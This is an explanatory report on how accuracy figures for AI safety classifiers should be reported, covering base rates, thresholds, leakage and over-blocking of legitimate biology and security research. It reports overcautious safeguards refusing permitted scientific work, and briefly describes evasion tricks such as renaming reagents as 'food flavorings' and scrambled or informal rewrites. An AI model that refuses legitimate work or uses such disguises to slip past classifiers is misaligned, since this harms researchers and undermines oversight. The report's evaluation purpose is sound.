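# Reporting standards for AI safety classifiers: what should accompany a claim of accuracy

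## What does an accuracy figure for a safety classifier say?

A safety classifier labels text or other inputs as harmful or benign. Companies that run large language models use classifiers to catch requests for help with weapons, malware or fraud, and to catch the model's answers. Every classifier passes some harmful items and flags some harmless ones, but the public often gets only a single percentage. For example, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with "96% accuracy in preliminary testing". A reader can conclude very little from such a figure without knowing how often each kind of error occurs and how many harmful items the test contained.

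### What a classifier inspects and what a flag triggers

The simplest classifiers read one piece of content. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, compares classifiers of this kind, which it calls "guardrail models". Some products screen the user's prompt, some screen the model's response, and some do both. Screening the prompt can stop abuse before the main model spends any computation on it, while screening the response can catch harmful answers to requests that looked innocent.

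Classifiers that read the prompt and the response separately can miss harm that is apparent only when the two are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got Anthropic's models to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which looks harmless to a classifier that reads only the response. The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Other systems examine more than a single exchange. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that a single message may look harmless when the pattern across a long conversation does not. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for misuse by an account as a whole.

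An error rate depends on whether it is measured per message or per account. If a classifier wrongly flags one benign message in a thousand, a user who sends a thousand benign messages will get one false flag on average. The error rate per account is then far higher than the 0.1% rate per message.

What happens after a flag varies even more. In the two-stage design of Cunningham and colleagues, a first classifier that uses little compute passes about a tenth of traffic to a second that uses more, and a flag at the first stage does not itself cause a refusal. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (the public report on testing and safeguards) describes classifiers that read the model's internal activations and pause the response while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. Anthropic sometimes adds instructions that steer the model's answer, and in a narrow set of cases stops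 the answer. For ChatGPT, a flag usually leads to a warning or a blocked response, and to a ban only in "a very limited set of circumstances", according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Flags for possible violence go to trained staff, who can dismiss the case, ban the user or, where they see an imminent and credible threat, notify the police. The effect of a false alarm on a user may therefore range from a brief delay to the loss of an account.

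### The four outcomes and the measures built from them

To test a classifier, an evaluator runs it on items that already carry a reference label, meaning the label that the evaluator treats as correct. Each item then falls into one of four groups:

- true positives (TP): harmful items that the classifier flags
- false negatives (FN): harmful items that it misses
- false positives (FP): benign items that it flags
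- true negatives (TN): benign items that it passes

All the basic measures are calculated from these four counts. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) presents the counts in a two-by-two table called a confusion matrix.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all items labelled correctly | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) |
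| Detection rate (also recall, sensitivity or true positive rate) | share of harmful items that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) |
| False positive rate | share of benign items that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Prevalence | share of all items that are harmful | (TP + FN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) |

Most of the confusion comes from the denominators. A false positive rate of 1% means that the classifier flags 1% of benign items. It is easy to misread as meaning that 1% of flags are wrong, but if nearly all items are benign, nearly all flags can be wrong at that rate.

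Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system flags the item. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms, so a detection rate should be reported with the false positive rate at the same threshold. Operators often choose the threshold based on how many flags they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

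A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials, traces one by sliding the threshold along the scores. The classifier accepts nothing at one extreme and everything at the other. At one threshold in between, it accepts 31% of the items sought and rejects 94.6% of the rest. Evaluators often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing.

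The area under the ROC curve averages performance over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. An operator who can flag at most 1% of benign traffic uses only the leftmost hundredth of the plot, and two classifiers with equal areas can perform quite differently there. The area also depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the area stays the same, but many more benign prompts can end up above a fixed threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set classifiers to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the language model whose internal states the classifiers read, without changing the thresholds. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the area changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 main comparisons.

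### A million exchanges

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier detects 95% of them. The table compares this classifier, at two false positive rates, with one that never flags anything.

| | 1% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges caught | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 5 | 5 | 100 |
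| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 1,000 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 8.7% | undefined |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The useless system has the highest accuracy, and accuracy here hardly depends on whether the classifier catches any harm. With the false positive rate held at 1%, raising the detection rate from zero to 100% raises accuracy only from 98.99% to 99.00%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns of the same problem in systems that predict risky behaviour by AI agents. When most records carry no risk, correct negatives can keep accuracy high even if the predictor misses much of the risk.

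The objection is much older than AI. In 1884 J. P. Finley published the results of an experimental tornado-forecasting programme in the United States, in which more than 95% of his forecasts were correct. Critical papers followed within six months (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Only 100 of Finley's 2,803 forecasts called for a tornado. According to NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had forecast "no tornadoes" every time.

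Precision falls so low in the example because benign exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, gives the general relation:

precision = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

In 2000, Axelsson brought this formula to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He began with a medical test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. He then imagined a computer installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even with perfect detection, the false positive rate must be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be genuine. Cutting the detection rate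 to 70% lowers that share only to about 58%, so when harm is rare, the share of genuine alarms depends mainly on the false positive rate.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent reoffending, uses the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate. For half of all flags to be right at a prevalence of 1%, that ratio must be at least 99. At the prevalence in the million exchanges, it must be at least 9,999, so a classifier with a 95% detection rate can wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 benign exchanges.

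How much low precision matters depends on where the flags go. Axelsson concluded from studies of operators in power stations and mills that most people would have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false. For the better of the two classifiers above, 91% of flags are false. This is a serious defect if the flags go to human reviewers. It is tolerable in a first-stage classifier that only passes exchanges to a second classifier, where the false flags add computation.

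A precision figure from one setting therefore can't be applied to another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports results from outside AI safety for one detector on three pools of data. Precision averaged 95.5% on the two pools where 100% and 82% of the items were positive. It was 18.3% on the pool where 10.5% were positive, close to the 17.7% predicted by the formula above. Operators seldom know the prevalence of harm in their own traffic, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of prevalences. In its example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of benign interactions. Its precision is 47.6% if one interaction in 100 is an attack and 8.3% if one in 1,000 is. This seems the right practice, because it shows the reader how much the result depends on a guess about prevalence.

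### How the test set changes the accuracy

Accuracy also depends on prevalence, in this case the prevalence in the test set:

accuracy = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false positive rate)

This is a weighted average of performance on harmful items and performance on benign ones, and whoever assembles the test set chooses the weights. Take a poor classifier that misses 40% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. On a test set that is half harmful, its accuracy is 79.5%. With one harmful item in ten the accuracy is 95.1%, and with one in a hundred it is 98.6%. The classifier has not changed. (Accuracy stays put only when the classifier does equally well on both kinds of item. Saito and Rehmsmeier have an example with 60% right on each: accuracy is 60% whatever the mix, while precision drops from 60% to 33% as positives go from half of the items to a quarter.)

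The share of unsafe prompts varies widely across real test sets. Of the public sets that Artificial Analysis used, ToxicChat has roughly 7% toxic prompts, and XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts out of 450. A classifier that never flagged anything would be about 93% accurate on ToxicChat and 56% accurate on XSTest.

The mix of harmful and benign requests in a test set can even determine which of two systems has the higher accuracy. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the safeguards of two OpenAI models, counting both blocks and refusals by the model itself. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of benign ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. On a test set with equal numbers of each kind of request, Astra would have the higher accuracy, 89.1% against 82.6%. If only one request in ten were harmful,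 Sol would have the higher accuracy, 95.7% against 94.1%. The separate rates show that Astra's safeguards stop more harmful requests but also more benign ones.

Accuracy on a balanced test set is the average of the success rates on harmful and benign items, which makes it useful for quickly comparing classifiers on the same items. But the two rates cannot be recovered from the average alone. A classifier with 96% accuracy on a balanced set could miss 8% of harmful items and never raise a false alarm. It could also miss nothing and flag 8% of benign items, which would mean about 80,000 false alarms over the million exchanges.

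Artificial Analysis uses the F1 score as its headline number. F1 combines precision and recall, so a large number of correct negatives does not raise it. It still changes with prevalence, because precision does, and Artificial Analysis also reports the rates for unsafe and safe content. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences and found that more than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part.

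### Who relies on the figure

Different readers need different numbers, most of which they can work out from the four counts and the threshold. A user needs to know how often the system flags innocent conversations like their own. This false positive rate may be well above the average for all traffic. The user also needs to know what happens after a flag and how to appeal.

A regulator has more reason to ask how much harm gets through. To estimate that, the regulator needs the prevalence of harmful exchanges as well as the detection rate, since a classifier that misses 5% of them lets through 5 out of 100 but 5,000 out of 100,000. If people review the flags, the regulator also needs the precision and the daily number of flags to judge whether the reviewers can keep up.

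Accuracy claims matter to rival developers because companies share safeguards. Anthropic said it would share the approach behind its nuclear classifier with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that others could build similar ones. A company considering this has its own traffic and prevalence of harm. It can make a first estimate of the false alarms it would face from both error rates at a stated threshold, but not from an accuracy figure.

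People deciding on a release have to choose a threshold and accept its errors. Artificial Analysis suggests that child-safety and clinical tools should favour catching harm, even if that means more false alarms, while consumer chat and creative tools should favour leaving safe content alone. To choose, decision-makers need both the detection rate and the false positive rate at each threshold under consideration, measured on the harms the release could enable.

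## Which false positive rate should be reported?

A classifier's false positive rate depends on which benign items the evaluator chose. Small talk, school homework and a chemist's questions about work are all benign, but a classifier that detects content about chemical weapons may flag them at very different rates.

### One classifier, four rates

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) shows how large the differences can be. The team trained one classifier for prompts and one for responses to catch chemical-weapons content, then ran the pair on several kinds of ordinary material, including chemistry questions from MMLU (a broad set of exam questions) and GPQA (graduate-level questions).

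| Material | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU chemistry questions | questions flagged | 1.50% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | questions flagged | 26.05% |
| 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat | queries blocked that the model had not refused | 3.4% |
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | increase in refusals | 0.38% |

The false positive rate on the graduate-level questions is 17 times the rate on the easier ones. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' limited ability, since telling advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry takes expertise. They found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer benign questions at the same robustness to attack. This suggests later systems could do better, but chemists using this one would still have faced the higher rate.

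Exam questions are an imperfect stand-in for what chemists ask a chatbot. The WildChat sample is closer to real use, but a language model selected its queries only by whether they were about chemistry. Some may have been harmful, so some of the 3.4% may have been blocked correctly.

### What the 0.38% counts

For production traffic, Sharma and colleagues measured the increase in refusals. They drew 5,000 conversations at random from free and paid users of Claude.ai and compared refusals with and without the classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, equivalent to 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's announcement of the classifiers, the increase was not statistically significant. The paper doesn't describe any labelling of these conversations as harmful or benign, so some of the extra refusals may have been correct.

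The increase in refusals from adding classifiers also leaves out what the model refuses by itself. In the chemistry sample from WildChat, Claude refused 3.6% of the queries and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, so someone asking these questions would have got no answer 7% of the time. The increase matters to a developer deciding whether to add the classifiers, but users are affected by the total. Neither figure is the classifiers' own false positive rate. The increase doesn't count benign questions that a classifier flags but the model refuses anyway.

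Later accounts blur these distinctions. Cunningham and colleagues, in their paper on the successor system, call the 0.38% a "refusal rate". Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as an increase in refusals "on harmless queries", although the sample was random traffic. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* presents it as a false positive rate, with roughly one in 260 legitimate queries wrongly flagged, which the original measurement doesn't support.

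### The successor system

Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to give a rate of 0.1% on WildChat. In different places they call this a refusal rate, a flag rate and a false positive rate. The developers chose the rate themselves, so readers learn little about the classifier from the fact that it meets it.

The refusal rate on other traffic at the same setting is more informative. Two systems with the same 0.1% setting on WildChat refused different shares of Anthropic's production traffic. The exchange classifier, which reads prompt and response together, refused 0.038%. The team's own version of the older design, which has separate classifiers for prompts and responses, refused nearly twice as much, at 0.073%.

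In the final system, the first of the two stages reads the model's internal activations. Anthropic ran it in shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without acting on the result. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier 0.38%, which would be a fall of 87%. The two figures are hard to compare because one is a share of queries and the other an increase in refused conversations. The older classifiers also covered only chemical weapons, while the newer ones cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well. A better comparison is with the team's own version of the older design, which had a rate of 0.073%. The new rate of 0.050% is about a third lower. Two intermediate designs had lower rates still, but the team chose the final one because it uses little compute and resists attack.

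### Why a flag rate is not a false positive rate

The 0.05% includes correct flags as well as false ones. Harmful items contribute to the flag rate through the detection rate, and benign items through the false positive rate:

flag rate = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Solving for the last term gives:

false positive rate = (flag rate − prevalence × detection rate) / (1 − prevalence)

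The flag rate is a weighted average of the detection rate and the false positive rate. Any useful classifier flags harmful items more often than benign ones, so the flag rate is an upper bound on the false positive rate. The lower bound is zero, because every flag might be correct.

The gap between the false positive rate and its upper bound depends on prevalence. The table uses a flag rate of 0.05% and an assumed detection rate of 95%.

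| Prevalence of harmful queries | Share of flags that are correct | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.9% | 0.049% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19% | 0.041% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 76% | 0.012% |
| 1 in 1,900 | 100% | 0% |

If harm is very rare, the flag rate is a reasonable approximation of the false positive rate. But a reader needs an estimate of prevalence to know whether harm is rare enough, and the developer is much better placed to make one. Reviewing a random sample of the flags would mostly settle the question. If the flag rate were 0.05% and reviewers judged 80% of the flags to be wrong, the false positive rate would be close to 0.04%.

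The same caution applies to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. When its classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) points out that this figure includes requests that were rightly flagged, so it gives an upper limit on total disruption but not the false positive rate.

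### The threshold and the detection rate

Because the false positive rate moves with the threshold, a developer should also say how it chose the threshold. Sharma and colleagues give their rule. They tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one with the highest detection rate on a set of attacks, subject to three limits on false positives:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more than the unguarded model on WildChat conversations with several turns
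- at most 5% on single WildChat queries
- at most 5 percentage points more than the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a benchmark of excessive refusals

A reader can see from this what the developers were prepared to tolerate, and could disagree with it.

The 2025 paper's abstract gives results for two systems, so it is easy to pair a detection rate with the wrong false positive rate. The prototype that human testers attacked for thousands of hours refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and an improved version covering the same harms refused about 1.74%. The 0.38% belongs to the later chemical-weapons classifiers, which were not the system the human testers attacked. With those classifiers, the guarded model refused over 95% of held-out attack attempts, compared with 14% without them.

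To compare classifiers, evaluators can fix the false positive rate and report how much harm each one catches. Cunningham and colleagues set every classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a dataset of general conversations, and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. Their best activation-based classifier let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, almost matching one that uses much more compute. However, it flagged benign scientific requests more often, a difference that scientists would notice but that the equal rates on WildChat did not show. The paper does not report how large this difference was. A second comparison, at a fixed false positive rate on benign scientific requests, would have shown how much detection the activation-based classifier loses when it must flag those requests no more often than the other classifier.

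A claim of improvement should also include both the false positive rate and the detection rate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. If the new classifier still catches everything harmful that the old one caught, false alarms on the same traffic fell by at least that much, because all the flags that disappeared were false. If it catches less, some of the reduction comes from harmful content it now misses. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no detection rate. The announcement is good evidence that users will see fewer interruptions, but weaker evidence that the classifier has become better at telling harmful biology from benign biology.

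### The unit and the stage

The figures above are for questions, queries, conversations and sessions. A rate per session or per account is higher than the rate per request. If every session had 50 requests and each request had an independent 0.1% chance of a flag, 4.9% of sessions would contain at least one. In practice flags probably cluster, because a user who works on viruses asks about them repeatedly, so the same 4.9% of sessions could contain many more flags. A developer that counts sessions should also give the rate per request and the typical length of a session.

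It also helps to know what the classifier reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks on its Opus 5 and 5.5 models cover files, web search results and memory as well as the user's message. Text that the user did not write, and may not have seen, can therefore trigger a fallback to another model. A test on short typed questions would miss false alarms caused by such text.

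In a system with several stages, each stage has its own flag rate. The first stage of the successor system sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, while the whole system flagged 0.05%, so about one escalated exchange in 110 would have ended in a refusal. The 5.5% affects computing costs, but the 0.05% is the rate that matters to users. The detection rate also has to be measured for the whole system, because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

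### Breakdowns by field and language

The false positive rate on all benign traffic is the average of the rates for each group of users, weighted by the group's share of that traffic. A small group barely affects this average even if its own rate is high, so a service can have an overall rate that looks negligible and still be unusable for some specialists. A group's highest possible rate is the overall rate divided by the group's share. With an overall rate of 0.05%, a field that accounts for 0.1% of benign traffic could have half of its queries refused. This is an extreme case, since it requires every false positive to fall on that field.

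A developer should publish separate false positive rates for the fields closest to the harm. For a chemical-weapons classifier, these are research chemistry, toxicology and industrial safety, with school chemistry reported separately. Sharma and colleagues did part of this with their two sets of exam questions, which produced the most useful number in the paper for a chemist. Cunningham and colleagues give no such breakdown for the successor.

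Neither paper reports false positive rates by language. The 2025 classifiers were trained partly on translated text, but that does not show how often they flag harmless questions in Portuguese or Hausa. As with fields, if a language makes up 1% of benign traffic, the false positive rate in that language could be as high as 5% even if the overall rate is 0.05%.

### Which blocks count as false

Developers can also change the false positive rate by changing what they count as an error. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless, a practice that its *Redeploying Fable 5* calls a "safety margin". A request must look very clearly safe to get through, because classifiers miss some dangerous content and attackers can sometimes trick them. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the document calls the resulting blocks false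 positives.

In September 2026, however, Anthropic defined false positives for the newer Fable 5.1 as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". Read literally, this definition excludes blocks made as a safety margin, because they are intended, even though the user gets the same fallback whether or not the block was intended.

The same ambiguity affects professional security work. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic acknowledged that many of the actions it blocks are part of routine security testing. It restricts them until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users. A security tester whose legitimate request is blocked would call that a false positive, but the developer can count the block as correct.

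A policy change can also look like an improvement in the classifier. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and says this is partly because Anthropic now allows the model to be used to find software vulnerabilities. Users benefit either way, but the announcement does not state how much of the reduction came from better classification.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a flag was right. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times, describes users whom Anthropic cut off without knowing whether they meant to develop a pathogen. A developer could report such unresolved cases, intended blocks of benign requests, and plain errors as three separate groups, because a single total doesn't show how the unresolved cases were counted.

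### Should missed harm or false alarms come first?

In 2025, Anthropic told TIME, for *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that it wanted to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses. But a year later it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

Anthropic gives several reasons. Its tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and harmful work in biology often looks like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The company also argues that otherwise it would have had to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

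Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful, answering a harmful request causes a loss of M, and blocking a benign one causes a loss of A. Blocking has the lower expected loss when p × M > (1 − p) × A, or equivalently when p > A / (A + M). If missing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to block any request with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, and nearly all of those blocks may be false alarms. Sending the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it lowers A, which justifies a still lower threshold.

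Critics can accept this formula and dispute the values used in it. M should include only the harm that a block prevents. In SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks calls the safeguards "speed bumps rather than barricades" and doubts that they will stop attackers with time and resources. Anthropic partly agrees, saying it probably can't prevent every general method of bypassing its safeguards. It aims to make those methods slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. If that works, M is still large, but how well it works has to be tested.

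A false alarm may also do much more harm than annoying the user. *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, a first-person account on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a researcher in Nigeria who tried to use ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek to design a Lassa fever vaccine after the government called for one. The author considers the safeguards important but asks what happens when they restrict work meant to prevent disease. In such a case, a block does the same kind of harm the classifier exists to prevent, though probably on a much smaller scale.

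Other specialists reported similar trouble in 2026. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* argues that refuse-first models disrupt legitimate biology. It quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who uses AI for bioengineering and described his daily experience in May 2026 as "one of frustration". In cybersecurity, SC Media reports that researchers including Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained publicly that benign tasks were blocked. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the restrictions also kept several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5, because some of their test prompts were refused or went to the weaker model.

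These accounts show the problem is real, but not how common it is. People whose work goes smoothly have little reason to post about it, and none of the complaints includes a count of the requests that succeeded. LatchBio's benchmark, which tests capability and caution together, is a step towards proper measurement. Anthropic's own statements are stronger evidence. Even after the August update, it said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development, because requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

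Access programmes are a partial solution, because they let a developer keep a strict threshold for the public while loosening the safeguards for specialists it has checked. In 2025 Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after reviewing their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with its policies and their information security. It has since set up a biology access programme with the US government.

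A trusted access programme does less for specialists who are not admitted. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user of the company's models complains that broad restrictions add another barrier for scientists in Brazil and other countries where access to software, reagents and institutional support is already unequal. Checks on an organisation's standing and information security could well favour large, established laboratories. A developer with such a programme should therefore report separate false positive rates for specialists inside and outside it, and the number of applicants it turned down.

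## How should the test set be built, labelled and kept apart?

Error rates are informative only if the test items are new to the classifier. If information about those items reaches the training data or the developers' decisions, a problem machine-learning researchers call leakage, the classifier can score well by recognising them. A held-out test set is one that was not used to train the classifier, choose its threshold or revise it. Even without leakage, a test set can mislead if its labels are wrong or follow someone else's definition of harm.

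Leakage is common in published research. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reviews of machine-learning papers from many fields. The reviewers found errors, including leakage, in 11 of 58 software engineering papers, 48 of 71 clinical epidemiology papers and all 62 papers in one radiology review.

### Duplicates and paraphrases

The usual way to make a test set is to shuffle a collection and set part of it aside. If the collection contains copies, many test items will also appear in the training data. When 80% of items go to training, a test item with one copy elsewhere in the collection has an 80% chance of that copy being in the training data. With three copies, the chance that at least one is in the training data is 99%. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) found 67,523 exact duplicates among the 97,479 items of a benchmark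 for detecting passwords and keys in software code. Those duplicates contained only 6,837 distinct texts.

Duplicates can raise scores considerably. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) compared accuracy before and after removing duplicates from six malware datasets. Accuracy fell by 5.3 to 10.5 percentage points on the four datasets with substantial leakage and by no measurable amount on the other two. (Some of a drop like this can come from having less training data.)

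Removing texts that look alike can still leave related texts in both the training and test sets. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) studied 262,276 Reddit posts, many of them altered copies made to enlarge the dataset. In a random split, text matching flagged 29.1% of test posts as near-duplicates of training posts. Tracing the altered copies back to their originals showed that 50.2% of test posts shared an origin with a training post, including 30% of the posts that text matching had passed. Boulila and colleagues also cite a study by Hammad and Rababah in which macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes, fell from about 0.96 to 0.67 when they split the data by original post and oversampled only the training part.

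The remedy is to group each item with its copies, paraphrases and translations before splitting, and to keep each group on one side of the split. *Not Safe for All* (2026), which examines how safety filters for image generators treat dialects, did this with each prompt and its five dialect paraphrases. A search for remaining overlap is a useful second step, but it finds only the kinds it was designed to find. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small open classifier for Russian and English. The search reported there found at least 27.1% of a Russian set of attacks in the training data, but only 0.07% of an English translation of the same items, because it could not match text across languages.

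### Synthetic items and shared templates

Real requests for help with weapons are rare and sensitive, so developers often have a language model write the test items, as Anthropic did for its nuclear classifier. Synthetic data lets a developer cover every category in its policy and pair harmful items with benign ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open classifier from Astroware AI, describes a benign counterpart for every harmful subcategory, with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. A classifier that only reacts to alarming words will do badly on such pairs.

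However, freely generated prompts tend to be clean and uniform in style, which according to *HaloGuard 1.0* inflates apparent accuracy compared with real traffic. The problem gets worse when the same model, working from the same instructions, writes both the training and test items, because the classifier can then learn that model's style. If one model writes the harmful items and another the benign ones, the classifier may be able to predict the label from style alone. Oblakov and colleagues used two different models in this way for a small block of role-play items, about 0.1% of their training data, but they put most of their role-play framings around both harmful and benign text so that the framing would not reveal the label.

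Their tests also show how narrowly a classifier can learn a template. One transformation scrambles Russian text as if typed with the wrong keyboard layout. An early version of the classifier had trained on a scrambling that treated a few letters differently from the one in the test, and it missed 67.5% of the harmful requests. After the developers matched the two scramblings and rebalanced the training data, it missed 12.5%. The matching may not explain the whole improvement, since the rebalancing could also have helped. Still, the 12.5% is a poor guide to performance on disguises that the developers have not thought of. The released version missed 30.7% of harmful requests that had been rewritten informally, a disguise absent from its training.

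Developers should split synthetic data by template, by the original prompt behind each set of variants, and by generator. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests AI tutors, keeps each family of related questions together, with 18 families per subject for development and 42 for testing. I would be wary of any synthetic test set without some items written by people or taken from real use.

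### Thresholds and repeated revision

A developer can leak information from the test set without training on it, by using it to choose the classifier's threshold. Suppose the developer sets the threshold just above the highest score among 1,000 benign test items. It can then report no false positives, yet the next benign item of the same kind has a one in 1,001 chance of scoring higher than all of them. The size of the distortion varies. When Oblakov and colleagues looked for the best threshold on each of their development sets, macro-F1 rose by at most 0.003, but on one subset of Russian replies it rose by 0.061. A developer can avoid this distortion by choosing the threshold on a third set of items, usually called a validation set, that is separate from the training and test sets.

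A team that repeatedly tests a classifier, studies its errors and revises it will gradually fit it to the test set. Picking the best-scoring version also inflates the score, because some of its lead is luck. If 20 versions each catch 90% of harmful items and their errors are independent, the best score on a test of 500 such items will average about 92.5%. Versions of one classifier share many errors, so picking the best would inflate the score by less than this, but studying the errors would inflate it further.

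To guard against this, developers can reserve a set and score it once, after the last revision. Oblakov and colleagues did so. They had used three other sets to accept or reject changes, but did not record how often. The false positive rate on benign replies was 4.3% and 19.3% on two of these development sets, and 56.3% (40 of 71 replies) on the reserved set. The gap doesn't measure the effect of revision alone, because the reserved replies were harder. They were continuations of role-play from attempted jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). Only because the developers published this unfavourable result can readers see that the development figures did not predict the rate on this material.

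### Public benchmarks in the training data

Anyone can download a public benchmark, and its items spread into other datasets. Oblakov and colleagues found 21.3% of the prompts from Aegis 2.0, a public safety benchmark, in their own training data, even though they had tried to remove them. Removing the exact matches and rescoring the classifier left its F1 score practically unchanged. The overlap had a larger effect on S-Eval, a set of attacks. One category used jailbreak templates that appeared word for word in the training data, and the classifier detected 99.6% of the attacks in that category. Excluding it lowered the overall detection rate from 80.6% to 78.4%.

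Outsiders usually can't search a classifier's training data, but they can write new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open classifiers on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Nearly all the new prompts were harmful, so the two accuracies are not strictly comparable. But the different mix of prompts explains little of Qwen3Guard's drop, because at its overall error rates it would have scored about 83% on the new prompts.

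Young suspects the cause is that benchmark prompts entered the training data, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts may simply be harder, because their purpose is hidden behind business or research language, while many public prompts are blunt. A fairer comparison would match public and new prompts for difficulty. The paper's counts by source add up to 1,545 prompts rather than the stated 1,445.

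A developer should search its own training data for test items, report results with and without the overlapping items, and add new test items that it has kept private. A developer that builds on another company's model should also state that it could not search that model's training data.

A report can deal with all five routes briefly. The figures in these model sentences are invented.

| Route | Sentence for the report |
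|---|---|
| Duplicates and paraphrases | "We grouped each prompt with its copies, paraphrases and translations before splitting, and kept each group on one side." |
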